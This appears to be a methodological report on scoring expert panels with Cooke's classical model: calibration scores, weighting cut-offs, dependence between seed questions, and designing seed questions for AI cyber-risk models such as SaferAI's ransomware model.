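"Asymptotically" means the claim holds in the limit, as the number of seeds grows. "Average probabilities" means it concerns how often true answers land in each bin over the whole set. Cooke and Goossens imagine an expert who has given quantiles for many questions and then learns how the analyst will score them. She may now relabel her quantiles, for example by calling her 5% quantiles 10% quantiles. To maximize her expected weight, she would choose the labels that match her beliefs. The cut-off matters because, with enough seeds, an expert whose labels are wrong will almost certainly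 score below any positive cut-off and get zero weight, however narrow her ranges are. Colson and Cooke note that the version without optimization does not meet the conditions of the proof.

The objection is that the formula is not proper for a single answer. For example, Expert A answered 20, 40 and 70 percent on the unpatched devices question. Suppose she had instead reported 20, 21 and 70 without believing there was an even chance that the figure was below 21. If this were the only seed, her calibration score with either median would be 0.66 if the true answer fell between 20 and 70, and 0.11 if it fell outside. But her information score would rise from 0.39 to 1.52, so her combined score would nearly quadruple whatever the true answer was.

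The formula does penalize this trick if she repeats it. If she pushed all ten medians down, her counts would go from (1, 4, 4, 1) to about (1, 0, 8, 1), and her calibration score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.007. If the ranges on the other questions are similar, her combined score would fall by a factor of nearly 30.

A cleverer expert would move five medians down and five up. The true answers inside her ranges would still divide about evenly between the two middle bins, so her calibration would not fall, and her information score would still nearly quadruple. Adding more seed questions would not reveal the strategy, because her stated probabilities would still be right on average.

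Cooke and Goossens reply that scoring rules for individual questions proved unsuitable for setting weights. One reason is the coin-toss problem, in which grading answers separately can miss poor calibration. There are also practical defenses against distorted answers. An analyst who reads the answers will notice medians very close to the ends of the ranges, and reviewers can inspect the published assessments. Mixing the seed questions with the target questions can also discourage distortion, because the expert may have to distort answers she cares about.

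The claim is therefore correct as Cooke and Goossens word it, but it does not mean that honesty is always an expert's best strategy when there are ten questions. The formula discourages consistent exaggeration but protects much less against someone who understands the arithmetic and is willing to give strange answers.

Performance weighting gives experts no incentive to answer the target questions honestly. With global weights, an expert can earn a high weight by answering the seeds honestly and then skew her estimate of a target, such as how much a company's AI system helps attackers. The analyst has to address this when choosing the panel and by having experts disclose their interests.

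### When one or two experts are left in charge

Optimization often concentrates the weight on very few experts. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 later studies, the item-weighted combination was identical to the best expert's distributions.

Clients find zero weights uncomfortable. Cooke and Goossens's standard answer is that an expert with zero weight still has value, but other experts had already contributed what that expert knew, so including the expert would only have added noise. Zero-weight experts also show whether the result would survive the loss of the others.

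The answer is reasonable about accuracy but incomplete for a regulator. Suppose an agency deciding whether a developer may release an AI system receives a damage estimate from a panel of twelve experts. If the optimized weights give all the weight to one expert, the estimate is one person's opinion, selected by a test of perhaps ten questions. The agency would want to know this, especially if that person works for the developer or a competitor. Some studies prioritize representation. For example, the joint European and American studies of nuclear accident consequences used equal weights so that the different stakeholder groups would count equally.

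The choice of expert can also be unstable. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined a 2018 study of sea-level rise from ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seeds, and recalculated the weights on all 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight on some sets and all of it on others. The full set of 16 seeds gives a steadier result than 13, but a panel with ten seeds has even less data for choosing among its experts.

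The analyst can drop the optimization by setting the cut-off to zero and keeping everyone. The incentive proof then no longer applies, and performance often suffers somewhat. In Colson and Cooke's data, equal weights were better calibrated than non-optimized performance weights in 30 percent of studies. The weights can also stay concentrated, because most of the concentration comes from the calibration scores themselves. Without a cut-off, Managers 1 and 2 still hold almost 99 percent of the weight on the property panel, and Expert A still holds 99 percent against Expert B. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 seems a better compromise, since it is still positive and does not discard Manager 2 for a difference that could easily be luck.

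An analyst can pull the weights toward equality by scoring the experts as if there had been fewer seeds, the same adjustment used to compare studies. Treating the ten seeds as five raises Expert A's calibration score to 0.93 and Expert B's to 0.057, and Expert B's weight rises from 1 to 21 percent. Cooke originally suggested this for panels on which everyone is badly calibrated and one person would otherwise take all the weight. Hanea and Nane now think equal weights are a much better choice in that situation, and they would keep the adjustment for comparing studies. A simpler method is to average the performance weights with equal weights, which would give Experts A and B about 75 and 25 percent. With either method, the analyst must decide how far to pull the weights, and should do so before seeing the results.

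**Recalculating with one expert or one seed removed** shows how much the combined distribution depends on that expert or seed, but does not change the panel's weights. On the property panel, removing any one of eight seeds changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from one another. This happened because Manager 2's calibration score dropped below Manager 3's when certain seeds were missing, so the cut-off could admit Manager 3. Removing Manager 2 had a similar effect and raised the combined distribution's calibration score from 0.33 to 0.74, even though his weight had been zero.

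An expert with zero weight can still improve the calibration score of the combined distribution. Hanea and Nane describe an earlier ice-sheet study in which only two experts had weight, and removing either made little difference. Removing a third expert, who had zero weight, cut the combined distribution's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. His answers had helped set the range for each question, which affects the other experts' weights and the tails of the combined distribution.

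Larger panels appear to give steadier results. De Nooy removed each expert in turn from 49 studies and found that the calibration of the performance-weighted combinations varied little once a panel had 21 or more members, though few panels were that large. Removing seeds one at a time showed a weaker pattern. Item-weighted combinations became steadier from about 17 seeds, while global weights showed no clear trend.

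De Nooy tracked the calibration score of the combined distribution, which can stay the same even when the answers to the target questions change. For a risk model, recalculating those answers is a more useful check. If removing one panelist changes the 95% quantile of expected ransomware damage from $50 million to $400 million, the regulator should see both figures, along with the equal-weight result. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to the client choosing the equal-weight result, as long as that combination is acceptably calibrated on the seeds.

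## How many seed questions are needed and what happens when their answers move together

Most classical-model studies use about ten seed questions. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) gives 10 to 30 as the typical number. The 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 seed questions, and 17 of the studies used exactly ten.

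### What more seeds add

The calibration statistic grows in proportion to the number of seed questions if the mismatch between an expert's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies stays the same. An expert who keeps missing too often therefore scores lower as questions are added. The table compares Expert A, whose 90 percent ranges miss two answers in ten, with Expert D, whose ranges miss four in ten. For both experts, half of the missed answers fall above the range and half below.

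| Seeds | Expert A's score | Expert D's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 100 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.0003 | 1,400 |

Expert D misses four times as often as she should. She still passes the usual 0.05 cut-off with ten seed questions, but clearly fails it with twenty.

Luck also affects how many seed questions an expert misses. Calleo simulated experts answering 30 independent seeds. Those whose ranges were half the correct width scored below 0.05 in 96 percent of trials, and those whose ranges were 65 percent of the correct width did so in 65 percent. With ten seeds, these figures fall to 56 and 27 percent, calculated by adding up the probabilities of all possible counts. A ten-seed panel would thus fail to flag the milder overconfidence almost three times out of four, although such an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only about 71 percent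 of the time.

More seeds also make the weights more stable. When Colson and Cooke recalculated experts' scores on subsets of each study's seeds, the scores varied a great deal on small subsets and stabilized once a subset contained about 70 percent of the seeds. But they found no correlation between a study's number of seeds and how well its performance weights did on questions not used to set the weights. That is weak evidence that the number of seeds does not matter, because half the studies had ten seeds and none had more than 17.

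A cut-off of 0.05 becomes stricter as the number of seed questions grows, as Expert D's scores show. An analyst comparing a ten-seed biosecurity panel with a twenty-seed cyber panel therefore has to score both panels as if each had answered ten seed questions.

The same problem can arise within one panel when somebody skips questions. Excalibur then scores everyone as if they had answered only as many seeds as the person who answered fewest. If eleven cyber specialists answer all twelve seeds and a colleague answers seven, the scores become much less useful for telling any of them apart. It may be better to leave that colleague out of the scoring.

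### When one surprise moves every answer

These calculations assume independent seeds. Seeds that share a cause break this assumption.

Suppose ten seeds each ask what share of a different software product's installations remains unpatched at the end of the same quarter. During the quarter, a widely reported attack frightens companies into patching everything, so all ten true values come out lower than anyone would have guessed. An expert may have given sensible ranges for every product and still see all ten answers fall below her medians.

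In the extreme case, all ten answers always land in the same bin. Even if that is one of the two middle bins, the counts are (0, 10, 0, 0) and the calibration score is about 0.001, slightly worse than that of Expert B, who missed six answers out of ten. If the shared bin is an outer one, the score is far lower. A calibrated expert could never score well on these seeds, because the formula counts what is effectively one outcome as ten independent ones.

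In their guide, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to avoid dependence between seeds as far as possible. But analysts also want seeds that resemble the target questions, so they often take the seeds from a single source. Calleo points out that such seeds commonly cover one indicator in several regions, or one quantity on successive dates.

An expert's results can move together even if she knows the statistical behavior of the whole system and states exactly the right probabilities for each seed, because she does not know in advance how the shared cause will turn out. An expert with some advance information about the shared cause will be surprised less often, and her results will be less correlated. The ordinary score therefore most heavily penalizes experts who are calibrated but not especially well informed.

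### The design effect and the effective number of seeds

A calibrated expert's statistic averages 3, the number of degrees of freedom, when there are many independent seeds, and more when the seeds are positively related. The factor by which the average grows is called the design effect, written δ. The term comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one family tells you less about a city than interviewing ten strangers.

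The effective number of seeds is the actual number divided by the design effect:

effective number = N / δ

Calleo derives δ from the correlations between an expert's results on each pair of seeds. Calleo first converts each true answer's position in the expert's distribution to a standard normal scale, so an answer at her median becomes 0 and one at her 95% quantile becomes 1.645. So ρ is the correlation between her surprises on two seeds. Two quantities can rise together for years without producing correlated surprises if everyone expects the rise.

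When every pair of seeds has the same correlation, the formula for experts who state 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles is approximately:

δ = 1 + ((N − 1)/3) × (0.81ρ + 0.64ρ² + 0.45ρ³ + …)

The later terms add little. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the sum in the second bracket is about 0.63, so δ is about 2.9 and the ten seeds are equivalent to 3.4 independent ones.

The effective number of seeds levels off as the analyst adds more, because δ grows almost in proportion to N. Calleo keeps only the first term in the bracket to get an upper limit of 3.684 divided by the smallest correlation between any two seeds. Including the other terms lowers this limit. The table gives the effective number of seeds for three correlations.

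| Correlation between every pair | 10 seeds | 20 seeds | Limit with unlimited seeds | Calleo's simple limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 34 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

Doubling the number of seed questions from ten to twenty is still worthwhile when the correlation between their answers is 0.1, but at 0.5 it adds the equivalent of about half a question.

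### Correcting the score

The simplest correction divides the expert's statistic by the design effect, δ, before looking up the p-value. When δ is 2, this is the same as scoring ten seeds as five, the adjustment that raised Expert B's calibration score from 0.0018 to about 0.057, just above a cut-off of 0.05.

Excalibur already has a setting for this adjustment, "calibration power", which multiplies the number of seeds in the formula. Calleo shows that setting it to 1/δ is equivalent to the simple correction, so a design effect of 2 corresponds to a power of 0.5. Until now the setting had no statistical basis, and the official guidance discouraged using it to steer results. An analyst can now justify a value by estimating how closely the seeds are related.

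The correction is approximate because dependence distorts some patterns of error more than others. A more careful method is to simulate many calibrated experts answering equally related seeds and count how often they do as badly as the real expert. Simulation also works better with few seeds, when the chi-square approximation is poor.

Both versions use the size of the statistic and ignore the direction of the misses. If a shared surprise pushed every answer the same way, an expert's misses would fall mostly on one side. Expert B had three on each side, which looks more like ordinary overconfidence, yet the correction raises his score as much as if all six had been on the same side. An analyst should check the number of misses on each side before accepting a higher score.

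### How much difference dependence makes

In Calleo's main simulations, seeds lay at random points on a square, and nearby seeds were more closely related than distant ones. All the simulated experts were calibrated, so about 5 percent should have scored below 0.05. With the strongest dependence, these shares did:

| Seeds | Average design effect | Calibrated experts scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
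| 10 | 1.62 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.32 | 25% |
| 30 | 3.02 | 39% |
| 50 | 4.40 | 57% |
| 100 | 7.86 | 68% |

The 68 percent figure is for a panel with 100 seeds, far more than analysts normally use. With the usual ten, the figure is 14 percent, still nearly three times what it should be. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the formula treated each one as independent evidence, when all 100 together provided only about as much evidence as 13 independent seeds.

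When Calleo corrected the scores using the true correlations, the simulation-based version rejected 3.4 to 6.0 percent of calibrated experts in every setting. It rejected up to 12.9 percent when the correlations had to be estimated from the answers.

Correcting for dependence also makes overconfident experts harder to detect. With 30 seeds and fairly strong dependence, the corrected score flagged only about a third of the experts whose ranges were 65 percent of the right width, compared with 65 percent of them when the seeds were independent. With the same dependent seeds, the uncorrected score flagged 72 percent of the overconfident experts, but it also flagged 28 percent of the calibrated ones. Thirty closely related seeds do not provide enough evidence to separate the two groups well.

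Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 real studies under several assumed design effects. The ordinary score put 75 percent of the experts below 0.05, which indicates poor calibration. That share fell to 61 percent with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and to 53 percent with a design effect of 2, which is a generous allowance for dependence.

The optimized weights changed less, since they usually go to the one or two best-calibrated experts, whose order stays the same. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 percent of the weight in 29 percent of the studies. A design effect of 2 did so in 44 percent, but it changed which expert had the most weight in only 9 percent. These results show how sensitive the studies would be to dependence, but not how much dependence their seed questions had.

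Calleo estimated the dependence between seeds in three studies whose seeds covered similar quantities in several regions and periods. For instance, eight of the 21 seeds in the study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. Calleo assumed that two seeds were more closely related the more they had in common in region, period and type of quantity.

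| Study | Experts | Seeds | Effective seeds, main estimate | Effective seeds, other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 15 | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 8 | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and growth | 6 | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

On the political violence panel, all fifteen experts had scored below 0.001. Correcting for relatedness raised the best score to 0.047, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated. One terrorism expert rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but fell back to 0.017 when Calleo based relatedness on type of quantity alone. The most robust change was on the oil panel, where the expert who had held all the weight rose from 0.011 to 0.107 and stayed above 0.05 under every assumption in the sensitivity check. A second oil expert gained about a sixth of the weight, but that result depended on the assumptions.

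### Why fairer scores did not give better answers

In Calleo's simulations, correcting the scores did not improve the combined distribution. Panels of eight experts answered 20 seeds, and Calleo judged the resulting combinations on 40 new questions with a fresh shared surprise, using a measure of error that rewards honest quantiles. When half the experts were miscalibrated, dependence was strong and no cut-off was applied, ordinary performance weights had an error 17 percent below that of equal weights, compared with 14 percent below for weights based on corrected scores.

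The ordinary score penalized some calibrated experts too heavily, but most of those it penalized heavily should have had little weight. Losing a calibrated expert who knew little barely harmed the panel's performance if a better-informed one remained. The corrected scores penalized everyone less, including the experts who should have had little weight.

Calleo therefore recommends the correction for interpreting scores, setting cut-offs and comparing panels, but does not claim that it improves forecasts. This seems right, though the simulated panels may not resemble real ones. An agency that plans to tell a specialist she failed a calibration test has good reason to correct her score first, even if the correction barely changes the panel's combined answer.

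### One set of answers is not enough to measure dependence

All experts on a panel are scored against the same true answers. If those answers all turn out higher than an expert's medians, she may habitually guess too low, or something unexpected may have raised them all. A single set of answers cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. An analyst who assumes a shared cause may therefore overlook an expert's bias, and one who assumes bias may penalize an expert for bad luck.

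Calleo reduces this danger by using only the order in which the true answers fall within an expert's distributions, from lowest to highest. A constant bias does not change the order, so it cannot be mistaken for dependence. But a surprise that moved every seed equally would not change the order either, so the method needs an assumed limit on how far dependence extends across the set. In all three case studies the estimate reached that limit, which means the result depends partly on the analyst's assumption. For political violence, loosening the limit reduced the effective number of seeds from 11 to 8, and tightening it raised the number to 14.

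Another kind of shared surprise makes all the answers more extreme without moving them in one direction. With a single set of seed questions, this can't be told apart from overconfidence across the whole panel. In simulations of this effect, the corrected scores still rejected 14 to 20 percent of calibrated experts. Earlier records of the same quantities could help with both problems by showing how often those quantities had moved together.

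Dependence also weakens tests that set weights using some seeds and check those weights on others. If one surprise affected the answers in both groups of seeds, an expert who happened to anticipate it would do well on both and look reliably skilled. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together when splitting the set.

### Benchmark seeds and the pace of AI progress

None of Calleo's data come from AI panels, so the following example is reasoned from the formula and is not a finding. Suppose that in March a panel of machine learning specialists answers ten seed questions, each asking for the highest score that any AI system will reach on a different benchmark by September. The benchmarks may test very different skills, such as programming, mathematics and biology. But if a better training method in May improves the leading systems on all of these skills, all ten scores could exceed the medians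 of every specialist who expected slower progress.

Those specialists would look badly calibrated, and anyone who had expected rapid progress would look well calibrated. A slow period six months later could reverse the ranking. The pace of progress would probably also affect the answers to the study's target questions, so a specialist's view of it is relevant. But one correct guess about the pace is only one piece of evidence, even if it produces ten correct answers.

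If, as an illustration, surprises on every pair of these benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.5, the panel would have at most about 7 effective seeds under Calleo's simple limit, and fewer than 5 under the fuller formula, however many it answered. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.5 in every pair, the effective number would be 3.4. Expert A's calibration score would then be 0.96 and Expert B's 0.16. The ratio between them would fall from about 460 to 6, and Expert B would pass a cut-off of 0.05 despite missing six answers out of ten.

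Adding more benchmarks would help very little. The analyst could include seeds that depend less on the general pace of progress, such as the gap between the two leading systems on one benchmark, though these may be less relevant to the targets. Repeating the exercise every six months would help more, because each round would test the specialists against a new period. Over several rounds, the analyst could also record how often surprises on different benchmarks coincide, and use that record to replace the assumed 0.5 with an estimate.

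## What makes a seed question relevant to a risk model node

A seed question is relevant to a node if answering it well takes much the same knowledge and judgment as estimating the node. To judge relevance, the analyst has to know exactly what the experts are estimating for the model. SaferAI's cyber models are a good first example.

### What SaferAI asks its experts

Murray and colleagues link each node in their ransomware model to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. The researchers picked five tasks of rising difficulty from each. For each task, the expert supposes it is the hardest one an AI system can solve and then estimates the node's value. In their methodology paper, the researchers define "solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of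 ten.

Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within the range. For the entry node at one level of AI ability, a cyber specialist might give a range of 60 to 80 percent, a best guess of 72 percent, and 60 percent confidence in her range. This format comes from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate).

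With ten nodes and five levels, each expert had to give 50 of these answers, or 200 numbers, in each round, explain their reasons, and revisit the answers after a workshop. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they worked on only one of the nine models. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

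The experts had equal weights, so their accuracy did not affect their influence. The training included "simple calibration exercises", in the methodology paper's words, but the researchers report no scores from them. The closest they came to a test with known answers was sending a reviewer twelve no-AI probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about one person's ability to spot planted errors, but it does not test whether anyone's ranges contain the truth as often as they should.

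Murray and colleagues note that no verifiable data connect benchmark results to changes in a node. Without such data, nobody can check answers to the target questions, but seed questions are still possible.

### Why probabilities are hard to score

The classical model scores ranges for quantities that can eventually be measured. It therefore best fits nodes that are quantities of this kind, such as the number of ransomware groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, and the damage from a successful attack. The SaferAI experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1.

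The remaining nodes are probabilities, which nobody observes. An attack on a particular company either succeeds or fails. Suppose an analyst used ten attacks as seeds, asked for a range for each one's probability of success, and recorded the true answer as 100 percent for a success and 0 for a failure. Every recorded answer would fall outside any sensible range. With five successes and five failures, the counts would be (5, 0, 0, 5) and the calibration score would be about one in two billion, however good the expert was.

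The meaning of a range for such a probability is also unclear. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, note that critics fault bounds on the probability of a one-off event for lacking an operational definition. No observation could show whether the "true" probability was inside the bounds. Hanea and colleagues would still ask experts for bounds, because thinking about high and low values may improve the best guess. They would put only the best guess into the model, and they admit that researchers have not tested the benefit of asking for bounds enough.

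SaferAI's ranges are easier to interpret because they cover only an expert's uncertainty about a node's average value and exclude chance variation in whether individual attacks succeed. An average value is in effect a rate, and analysts can write seed questions about rates.

### Restating the node as a frequency

When a probability can be read as a relative frequency, Hanea and colleagues recommend asking experts for quantiles of that frequency, as for any other quantity. The question for the entry node might become: "Of 1,000 attempts next year by such ransomware groups, using an AI system of the stated ability, how many would get into the small company they target?"

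The group of 1,000 attacks needs a careful definition, especially for later steps. For the step of moving through the network, it must include only attacks in which the attackers have already obtained higher privileges. Attackers may move several times during one attack, and the node covers all of those moves together, so the analyst should count attacks, not moves. Seed questions for this node need the same denominator, because an expert could know what share of all attacks spread through a network and still be far off about the share among attacks in which the attackers had already obtained higher privileges.

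Small groups are also a problem because they leave experts few values to choose from for their quantiles. Hanea and Nane imagine asking how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one can only give zero as her 5% quantile, which makes no more sense than giving 100 percent as a 95% quantile. With 1,000 attempts, experts can state three different quantiles for all but the rarest events.

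Finding seeds is harder than restating the target, because seeds have to be frequencies that somebody has counted. Murray and colleagues found that public data on attacks rarely provide them. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. The number of failed attacks is therefore usually missing, and the success rate can't be calculated without it.

### Using success rates from trials

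The organizers of a trial know how many attempts were made. For a seed question, experts might be asked what percentage of 200 attempts will succeed in a forthcoming exercise where testers use an AI system to try to enter copies of a small company's network. The true answer is a measured percentage, so the ordinary calibration score applies.

Murray and colleagues similarly propose registering their model's predictions before the results of uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. They think this may be the least noisy check available to them. If the panel also answered before publication, the same studies could supply seed questions and test the individual experts as well as the model.

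Large trials make better seeds because luck affects their results less. Suppose the true success rate is 60 percent and an expert, who is almost sure of this, gives a 90 percent range of 54 to 66. The observed rate would fall inside her range about 92 percent of the time in a trial with 200 attempts, but only about half the time in a trial with 20. The analyst should tell experts the number of attempts and remind them to allow for luck, which they do not need to do for the node itself.

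Controlled trials are a limited source of seed questions. Murray and colleagues point out that they are costly, cover only existing AI systems, and cannot realistically reproduce an espionage campaign by a leading state agency. A trial can come much closer to the real conditions of a ten-person ransomware group attacking a small company.

### Yes-or-no seeds

An analyst could instead ask experts for the probability of events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether any AI system will complete a named task by a given date. Cooke's original theory includes a calibration score for questions like these. The analyst groups the events by the probability the expert assigned and compares each probability with the share of events in that group that happened.

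Suppose a specialist gives each of ten events a 20 percent chance and each of ten others a 70 percent chance. Four of the first ten happen, and five of the second ten. The analyst applies the formula used for ranges to each group separately. The groups contribute 2.09 and 1.74, for a total of 3.84. With 2 degrees of freedom, one for each group, the calibration score is 0.15. The specialist passes a cut-off of 0.05, even though the events she thought had a 20 percent chance happened 40 percent of the time. With 40 events in the same proportions, her score would fall to 0.02.

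Real experts use more than two probabilities, which spreads the events over more groups. An expert who used ten different values for 20 events would have an average of two events per value. Range questions avoid this problem because they all share the same four bins. Hanea and Nane say that the discrete score therefore needs many more seeds to be reliable. They add that it has rarely been applied and that Excalibur does not include it.

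The discrete version also replaces the information score with entropy, which is highest, and therefore worst, for an expert who answers 50 percent to every question. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing discrete and range questions in one study, so a panel that gives ranges for its nodes should have range questions as seeds.

They also want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite a couple of studies that found a negative relationship between how well experts stated quantiles and how well the same experts judged the dependence between quantities. For most nodes, then, a frequency target with measured rates as seeds looks like the best combination. Yes-or-no seeds make sense mainly when the node is a one-off event and the panel can answer a long list of questions.

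### Scoring four-part answers

SaferAI and many ecologists prefer the four-part format to asking experts for the three quantiles directly, although asking directly would be simplest. The four-part format appears to reduce overconfidence, and people who dislike statistical language find it easier. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (2020), worked out how to use four-part answers in the classical model.

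They rescale each range to a 90 percent range, then treat its ends as the 5% and 95% quantiles and the best guess as the median. The specialist who answered 60, 80 and 72 percent with 60 percent confidence needs a range one and a half times as wide. Her lower end moves from 12 points below her best guess to 18, and her upper end moves from 8 points above it to 12, so her quantiles for the entry node are 54, 72 and 84 percent.

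Treating the best guess as the median is risky for SaferAI's models, because Murray and colleagues interpret it as the mode, or single most likely value. For a lopsided quantity such as damage, the two can be far apart. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow a normal curve on a log scale, with a median of $10 million and a 95% quantile of $100 million. Her most likely value is only $1.4 million. If she gives that as her best guess and the analyst records it as her median, about 92% of true answers will be above it, even if her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. On ten such questions, counts of (0, 0, 9, 1) would be unsurprising, and they give a calibration score of 0.003. Hemming and colleagues suggest telling experts in advance how the analyst will interpret their answers. Asking for the median would be safer for damage and other lopsided quantities.

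The researchers tried the conversion on an earlier study of the Great Barrier Reef, in which 58 volunteers answered thirteen questions by email. The questions were about the results of upcoming surveys, such as the percentage of coral that would be bleached at a particular reef. The volunteers belonged to eight randomly chosen groups, and the researchers combined the answers within each group in several ways.

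Only 23 of the 58 volunteers scored above 0.05 for calibration. Across the eight groups, the median calibration score was 0.36 for equal weights and for most versions of performance weights. The advantage of performance weights was that they gave narrower ranges, with a median information score between about 1.6 and 1.7 for the optimized weights, compared with 1.14 for equal weights. As a result, the median combined score was higher with optimized global weights (0.50) and optimized item weights (0.60) than with equal weights (0.41). Averaging the quantiles, a common choice in IDEA studies, scored lowest, at 0.14.

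These gains are modest, and they were measured on the same thirteen questions that set the weights. Some groups' optimized combinations also had less accurate central estimates than the median volunteer. Hemming and colleagues say that improvement in other studies is not guaranteed. But they did show that an analyst can score a panel that answers in SaferAI's format, so the format is not a reason to leave out seed questions.

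The researchers also recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero. Some volunteers in their study gave zero as both their lowest value and their best guess. The classical model does not allow this, so the researchers replaced the zeros with tiny positive numbers. On two questions the true answer was zero, which then fell just below those volunteers' 5% quantiles and counted as a miss. After the researchers raised the true answers slightly, the median calibration score rose above 0.53 for every method except averaging the quantiles. An AI risk panel could easily run into the same problem when asked about a type of attack that has rarely or never happened.

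### Choosing questions that resemble the node

Analysts classify seeds by subject and by timing. Hanea and Nane rank the four types as follows:

| | Result still to come | Past fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

A "result still to come" can concern the past if nobody has published it yet. In one example, experts meeting in November 2019 estimate the percentage of European children who went unvaccinated between 2015 and 2018, before the World Health Organization publishes the figures in December. Whether a seed question is in the same field as the target or an adjacent one depends on what the target covers. Confidential records of salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces are in the same field as a target about those provinces, but could count as adjacent if the target concerns the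 whole country or the European Union.

Another of their examples is closer to the difficulty with AI. Experts had to estimate the effects of a parasite on a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect, so there were no data on the pair. The analysts wrote seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. For a new kind of AI-assisted attack, the equivalent seeds would be about the same AI system used for another kind of attack and about the same attack carried out without AI. A panel that answered both kinds well would have shown that it understood the AI system and the attack separately, but not that it understood how the system changes the attack.

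A relevant seed question must therefore match the node in the reasoning it requires as well as in subject matter. An expert estimating the entry node infers a broad ability from a few solved tasks, considers which defenses would still hold, and combines the two. A question about when a company disclosed a vulnerability is within the field but requires only memory. Hanea and Nane want seed questions that make experts weigh several sources of uncertainty together, as the target questions do.

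A trial seed can reproduce this reasoning quite closely. The analyst gives the panel a real AI system's benchmark results and asks for its success rate in a trial whose results are not yet public. The experts then reason from benchmark tasks to practical success, as they do for the node. The node assumes that systems pass the tasks in order of difficulty, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not. This difference is hard to remove, so the analyst should list all the tasks that the real system solved, not only the hardest.

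The wording must also leave no room for argument about the answer. Murray and colleagues found that different sources give widely different values for the same cybersecurity statistic, often because of unstated assumptions. A seed should specify the source of its answer, the population, the unit and the date, and what happens if the source appears late or revises its figures. Otherwise the analyst has to choose among "true" answers after seeing the experts' ranges, and that choice could decide which experts get weight.

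Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the field review the seed questions for fairness. The questions should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert could form no judgment. Hanea and Nane also advise a trial run, in which one or two specialists comment on all the materials and estimate how long the answers will take. Reviewers cannot also be panelists, so using them leaves fewer candidates for the panel, which is a problem in a field where 34 of 43 people declined to take part. Some people who cannot spare weeks for a panel might agree to review questions for an afternoon.

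Hemming and colleagues describe the choice of relevant questions as subjective because the boundaries of a field are often vague. They say researchers do not yet know how distant a seed question can be from the target questions before it stops predicting performance on them.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A past fact works as a seed only if the experts cannot find it. Hemming and colleagues warn that when experts answer remotely, there is always a risk that they will look up the answer, and report that participants in another study discovered the source of the data. Hanea and Nane advise that experts answer such seeds with a facilitator present, in person or on a video call. The experts can then answer the target questions in their own time.

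SaferAI's procedure would make the answers to past-fact seeds especially easy to look up, because its experts work alone over several weeks and the first step of the IDEA protocol encourages them to investigate. A panelist can now get an answer within seconds from a chatbot that searches the web, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Before using a past-fact seed, the analyst could ask several such chatbots the question and discard it if any of them finds the answer. Seeds drawn from an unpublished dataset are safer, provided no panelist helped collect it or works for the organization that did.

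Seed questions about measurements that nobody has made yet are safer still, because a chatbot cannot look up the answers. An expert could still ask a chatbot for a forecast, and her score would then reflect their combined performance. That is acceptable if she also uses the chatbot on the target questions. If she uses it only on the seeds, she earns weight for judgment that she does not apply to the risk model's nodes. The simplest rule is to allow the same tools for both sets of questions and have panelists record what they used.

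Seed questions about future results can't be scored until those results arrive. Even on the Great Barrier Reef, which scientists monitor closely, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions that new data would settle within three to six months. An AI risk panel may have to combine some questions about future results with questions about past facts, answered under supervision.

Group discussion can also improve everyone's second-round score if one panelist knows a seed's true value and mentions it in the workshop. Scoring the answers experts gave before the discussion prevents this, but those scores measure their judgment before they heard from their colleagues, while the model uses the estimates they gave afterwards.

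### The burden on panelists

SaferAI's panelists already commit up to a month of part-time work to one model, according to Murray and colleagues. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, though they know of no study measuring how answer quality changes with the number of questions. At that rate, 50 estimates take two and a half days before any revision, and 15 seed questions would add three-quarters of a day.

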